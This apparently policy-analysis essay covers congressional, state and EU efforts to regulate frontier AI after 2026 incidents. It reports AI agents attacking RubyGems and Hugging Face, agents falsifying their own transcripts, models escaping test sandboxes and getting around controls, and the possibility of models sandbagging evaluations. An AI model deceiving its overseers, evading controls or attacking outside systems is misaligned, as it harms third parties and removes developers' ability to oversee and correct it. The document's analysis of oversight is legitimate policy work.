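The defence bill was an unlikely route for any of these measures. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to use it for a different AI measure, an exemption from antitrust law. The exemption would presumably help companies coordinate on safety. Within days, four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action claiming that the companies' coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The SAFE AI draft came out about seven weeks later, when only the final negotiators could have added it, and its sponsors were still asking experts for comments in late November.

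On 5 December, the same week as the December bills, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government first, and they withheld the methods. The National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to encryption after the companies' disclosures. Officials could respond within days because replacement standards already existed and the agency's job included promoting them, so recommending the switch didn't require a new law. No similar remedy existed for a model that escapes from a test.

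### Why attention did not become law

Lack of time explains part of the failure. The Hugging Face incident became public shortly before the August recess, and the September warnings came weeks before the House left to campaign. A committee could hardly have held hearings, agreed on a bill and brought it to the floor in that time. But congressional leaders set the calendar and could have changed it. In March 2020, also an election year, the first COVID-19 law went from introduction to Trump's signature in two days. In 2026 Johnson chose not to delay the recess, citing principle as well as lack of time.

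Presidential opposition better explains September. Supporters had little prospect of overriding a veto, and few Republicans wanted to use floor time on a bill their own president called unnecessary. Trump's opposition was specific to legislation. His administration had restricted two models in June and arranged the accord in September, so he evidently accepted some control over AI companies as long as he exercised it. His position also makes the effect of the "hoax" remark hard to isolate, because Republican leaders had their own objections and might have acted the same way without the remark.

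Party division matters less than it may appear. Hawley, Moran and Maloy are Republicans with their names on safety bills, and Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, publicly disagreed with Trump's description of the issue. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Klobuchar was negotiating with Thune while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light approach. Still, objections from Republican senators stopped the two fast-track requests, and Republicans controlled the floor in both chambers. The midterms will partly test how much party division matters. A Democratic House can pass a bill in 2027, but by WilmerHale's count Democrats will be short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, and far short of the number needed to override a veto.

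Company opposition can't be the whole reason nothing passed in September. Two leading companies were asking for binding rules or a slower pace that month, and Trump publicly ridiculed industry leaders who called for regulation. However, companies can more easily support strict federal rules when those rules look unlikely to pass. Lobbying probably had more effect on the text of bills than on whether they passed, as Anthropic's draft suggests.

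Preemption was the most stubborn disagreement over content and did the most damage before September. On 16 September more than a dozen groups wrote to Senate leaders that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The letter, ARI (2026), cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts, so the events that strengthened the case for a federal law also hardened opposition to preemption, the usual concession for passing one. All three December bills leave stronger state laws in place. That should satisfy the safety groups, but it removes much of what Republicans and companies stood to gain. Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act may be an early sign of this, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

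Members of Congress had also not united behind a single bill. In mid-September they were promoting three, which gave the main role to the Energy Department, Homeland Security and Commerce respectively, while the Senate's two sets of negotiators had published nothing. Kingdon's framework requires at least one workable proposal, and Congress had several, but none had a majority. The December bills are progress toward a common proposal because they agree at least on the Commerce Department and on a power to stop dangerous models.

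The position of the president and the Republican leadership seems the most important of these explanations. With their support, Congress could have found floor time in September and probably settled on one text, but better timing alone would not have been enough without it. The lack of an agreed text in July still hurt supporters, because they had no finished bill to demand when attention was highest.

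### The case for waiting

Johnson mainly argues that if Congress slows American companies down and China does not restrain its own, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. The leading companies have partly weakened this argument by slowing down voluntarily, but they can speed up again whenever a rival gets too close, and a statute would be much harder to reverse.

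A more technical objection is that the government isn't ready to do what the bills demand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint OpenAI recommends, warned that a testing requirement would work only if the federal testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint also relies on a market of private assessors that doesn't exist yet. If Congress now required the centre to approve every new model, the centre, with a budget of $10 million a year, would either delay releases for months or approve models it hadn't properly examined. Supporters can answer that agencies rarely get money and staff before a law gives them a task, and the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would allow some time to get both.

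Some people worry more about the power itself. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model while refusing the other, or holding back a competitor of a company his family has invested in. A licensing law could give such a president firmer legal ground. The think tank still wants Congress to legislate, because the administration already controls releases without public rules, and a statute could add disclosure and court review. The July FRONTIER bill, with its written findings and expiry dates, would have restrained the executive more than the existing arrangement does.

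Many safety advocates also preferred no law to the ones proposed before December. They feared that a weak federal statute would override the state laws and leave Congress uninterested in further legislation for years. Lehane disagreed, arguing that no first step will be perfect and that waiting is the greater risk. The advocates' caution looks better in hindsight because the December bills are stronger than the draft they opposed in June, though that will change if none of those bills passes and another serious incident happens in the meantime.

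### What an executive agreement can do

The accord took about three weeks from the first September warnings, and the June export controls took ten days from the order that preceded them, both faster than Congress could pass a statute. An agreement also needs no committee or 60-vote majority, and officials can revise it as models change. On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. If the companies meet these dates, they will have auditors more than a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

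Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the companies' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm on 30 December, before anyone has examined a model. The accord covers only the six companies that signed it. This president or the next can drop it, and it gives people harmed by a model no right to sue.

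Public promises can still have consequences. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The new House majority will have subpoena power from January, and its committees can ask each of the six companies for the auditor's name, the contract and any findings.

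## Writing laws that can use later findings

Laws on frontier AI can rely on evidence about models that have since been replaced. An evaluation describes one model, developers replace their models within months, and a bill often needs a year or more to pass and take effect. Similarly, a company that hires an auditor in December 2026 may replace the audited model before the auditor reports to its board. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by giving someone the job of collecting new evidence and the power to act on it.

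### Models released while a bill waits

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Between those dates Anthropic released six frontier models, not counting the smaller Haiku 4.5: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, the day Newsom signed the bill. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report reshaped SB 53, named Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the frontier models of March 2025, and Anthropic released the other five after that.

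New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, almost 22 months before it takes effect. Anthropic released at least ten frontier models between the bill's introduction and early December 2026.

The SAFE AI Act could take longer still. Hashim and colleagues say the draft's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. At Anthropic's 2025 rate of one model every two months, a developer would release nine models during that delay. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, which would be quick, most duties would begin around the end of 2028. By then, the developer would have released about twelve models since the sponsors published their draft.

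These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A duty to test new models applies to the twelfth model as much as to the first. Details such as a computing threshold, a list of dangers or a test method go out of date sooner. The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 gave little information about Opus 4.5, but a law requiring developers to publish such tests would have applied to both.

### Incident reporting in California, New York and the EU

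Officials can learn from incident reports about a model that didn't exist when legislators wrote the law. The developer is normally the first to decide whether an event is reportable, using its own logs, so what gets reported depends heavily on how the law defines an incident.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
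| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the state's financial regulator | AI Office |
| **What is reportable** | Mostly incidents that have already caused serious harm | Largely modelled on California's definition | "Serious incidents", which the Commission reads to include serious cybersecurity breaches |

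New York's deadline is the shortest of the three for most incidents, but a short deadline doesn't help if the law's definition excludes the incident. The summer 2026 incidents are a good test of these definitions, because many happened while companies were developing or testing models.

### Were the summer 2026 incidents reportable?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, has analysed both the Californian and the European rules. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes three incidents involving OpenAI's models. In May, agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. The third, the Hugging Face incident, involved about 1,200 agents, 700 of which went on to take part in the attack.

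Under SB 53, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Three of the law's four categories apply only after serious harm. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophic incident must involve 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This category comes closest, because some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts. But LawAI argues that a developer can't judge such a risk with confidence, which gives one that doesn't want to report an easy reason not to.

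New York's law wasn't yet in force. Had it been, its definition would probably have raised the same difficulty as California's.

The EU rules fit better, but only with some interpretation. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice address this by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

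A second difficulty is that the Act generally applies to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

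OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. LawAI has some stake in a generous reading of the rules, since its director advised the AI Office on the Code, as it says in its annual report. Still, the RubyGems incident came two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and a report in May could have warned officials that OpenAI's agents were attacking outside systems.

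In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) conclude that the law has to cover development itself. They blame the experimenters more than the models, saying that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents plenty of time and computing power, didn't monitor them, and relied on an inadequate sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a test. Better sandboxes would help, but they doubt that any sandbox can contain a sufficiently capable model. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for such research. Rules that apply only from release would come too late for this kind of accident.

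### Changing what developers must report

Executive Order N-9-26 told California's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to state law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI responded with its own recommendations. The first is to require reports of observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack, the theft of unreleased weights, or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. LawAI would also have developers report near misses and keep evidence of an incident for five years.

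LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings. These powers would give the state something like the National Transportation Safety Board for AI incidents. LawAI notes that SB 53 currently requires a developer to give only a brief account of what happened and when, why it is reportable, and whether the model was in use inside the company. Under SB 53, the state can't order a follow-up report or share a report with another developer that may have the same weakness.

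The main objection to wider reporting is the volume. MacCarthy and Beier cite an Axios report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. A small state office could easily miss the serious ones. The 12 trials with the logging software show how hard it is to decide what developers should report. The model got around a control, but it did so on a simulated network, in a test meant to find out whether it would. If developers must report every such result, officials will receive thousands of routine test reports, but if tests are exempt, a developer can leave out an escape because it happened during a test. A law could require an urgent report whenever a model affects something outside the test, and periodic summaries of the other results. That rule would cover the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents, but officials would hear about the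 12 trials later.

Companies may also be reluctant to report something that could lead to a fine. LawAI points to aviation, where people who report certain mistakes get some protection from sanctions. Under a softer version, the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Such protection may produce more reports, but officials would have to withhold it from reckless companies, which could otherwise avoid penalties just by reporting.

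### Independent audits

In an audit, an outside firm checks the developer's documents, controls and sometimes its models, and reports what it finds. Audits normally happen once a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

The audit proposed in OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law may check too little. In its commentary on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the audit would test whether a company followed its own safety framework. The company would write both the framework and the public report, and decide what to remove as a trade secret. An honest auditor could therefore approve a company that had promised very little. The institute suggests giving a regulator a confidential copy of the report with nothing removed, so that someone outside the company can check what is missing from the public version.

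Another weakness is that laboratories may pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would allow this as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent. But the government would need staff and methods it doesn't have. The audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, so it is too early to judge from them how well private auditors do.

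### Thresholds that keep up with the technology

A law also has to say which models it covers. SB 53 sets its threshold in computing operations, which a developer can count without testing anything and a regulator can check fairly easily. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. LawAI expects models below the threshold to outperform today's best models before long, and says it is unclear from public data whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack exceeded the threshold. It recommends that once a company counts as a frontier developer, the reporting duty apply to all its general-purpose models, including unreleased ones.

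A capability threshold would instead apply when a model can do something specified in the law, such as break into a well-defended network without human help. The developer or a government tester would use evaluations to decide whether it can. This is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it is partly circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires tests. A model that deliberately does badly on the evaluations could also stay below the threshold. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and even tests for cyber and biological risks aren't settled. Legislators can combine the two approaches by using computing power or spending to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what else the developer must do. Bommasani and colleagues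 recommended that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

LawAI has also published a proposal to let the cost of obeying a rule determine when it starts. In its example, a law restricting exports of dangerous models takes effect a month after the Commerce Secretary finds that an AI tool can tell which models the law covers. The tool must wrongly include at most 1 percent of models and wrongly miss at most 1 percent, cost at most $10,000 per check, and be available to every company on fair terms. One of the two writers generally favours strong regulation and the other prefers a hands-off approach for now, so the proposal is an attempt at a bargain between them. They admit that a Secretary who dislikes the law could delay the finding indefinitely. The proposal also assumes that cheap compliance tools will be available before the danger arises.

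### Changing rules after enactment

Legislators can let an agency fill in and update a law's details, based on public comments and its own expertise. LawAI wants California's emergency office to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident without another bill. But this process can be slow. The cyber incident law that Congress passed in 2022 needed a federal rule to define what companies must report, and the definition was still not settled four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

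Its commentary also warns that a body with the power to update its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, which in AI is usually the companies. Public comment and a duty to give reasons offer some protection but also slow updates. The commentary's most practical point is that if Congress overrides state laws at once and leaves the federal tests for later, there could be years with neither.

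A required review is slower but less open to abuse. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, from 2027, on whether the law's definitions need updating. The department can consider new technology and what other governments are doing, but only the Legislature can change the definitions. If legislators ignore the advice, the law stays in force, which is an advantage over an expiry date, but the old threshold stays too.

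Emergency powers are the fastest tool. The SAFE AI draft exempts them from its 18-month delay, and Jacobs said they are for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government restrict a risky model as well as shut it down, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The option to restrict is useful because an official who can only choose between a full shutdown and nothing may wait too long.

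An emergency power still depends on evidence reaching the official quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. On a literal reading, an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the assessment ended to report it. The power also depends on how the law defines an emergency. The July FRONTIER bill, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), covered models that carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. But its high damage threshold would have ruled out most incidents like those of 2026. A lower threshold would allow earlier action but also make it easier for an administration to punish a company it disliked.

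### How much evidence should come before law

All these tools require legislators to pass a law before the evidence is complete. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who would rather wait. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, first wants to know what dangers AI adds to those of existing computer systems. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

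There are good reasons for this caution. A legislature that guesses wrong can leave companies obeying a pointless rule for years, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Because new models are released so quickly, a detailed rule based on last year's models may also regulate the wrong thing.

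Casper and colleagues reply that waiting affects how much evidence there will be. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more proof. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

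That history shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one today is doing so. Casper and colleagues caution against treating the people they quote as a single camp. They are more critical of a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others call for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the authors had industry affiliations that the article didn't list, including Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead the California report. The article now acknowledges that some affiliations are missing. The omission is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

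Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence, including a national AI governance institute, a register of models, internal and outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. Most of these would require companies to investigate and document what they do, without forbidding any particular model. Such a requirement should need less evidence to justify than a ban, because it burdens companies less if the danger turns out to be small. Documentation can also change behaviour, since a company that has recorded a danger may have to explain in court why it did nothing. Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States with these goals and found substantial gaps in all seven.

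In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues started out more cautious but reached a similar position, calling for policies that generate evidence as part of their "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) present SB 53 as an attempt to do this. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can use what it learns to write better laws. However, because legislators dropped the audits, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

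LawAI's "radical optionality" puts government capacity first. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that nobody knows what future AI will be able to do, and that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore want governments to hire experts, secure access to information and create legal powers now, while avoiding heavy rules. This would help most with problems like the federal testing centre's small budget. But unless legislators also agree on the emergency powers, a government with capable staff and few binding rules could see a danger coming and still have little authority to stop it.

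These groups agree more than the debate suggests. The 2024 article demanded a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues mainly defend duties that commit a government to much less. They disagree about what should count as a heavy commitment and how long the lighter duties will be enough. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate in September thought the lighter duties were no longer enough. Their letter (ARI) said the summer's incidents showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and demanded binding standards set by the government.

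The incidents support part of that claim by showing that models can escape from tests and attack real systems, which in 2024 was mostly a prediction. None of them caused anything close to mass casualties, so someone who opposed SB 1047 for lack of evidence of that harm could still hold the same view. The RubyGems incident gives better support to Casper and colleagues, because the people asking for real-world evidence in May 2026 could not have known that some already existed. However, the unfinished European standards and the slow American cyber rule suggest that a demanding law can fail if nobody has prepared to run it. Together these cases favour starting with reporting duties and investigative powers, and paying for the staff to use them, before adding a licence that depends on tests nobody has agreed on.

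The results of SB 53 could help settle the argument, but outsiders may not see enough of them. Under the law, the public gets only a yearly summary that combines the incident reports. To judge whether reporting leads to better decisions, outsiders would need to see at least some individual cases and what officials did about them. LawAI's proposal to publish anonymised findings would make that possible.
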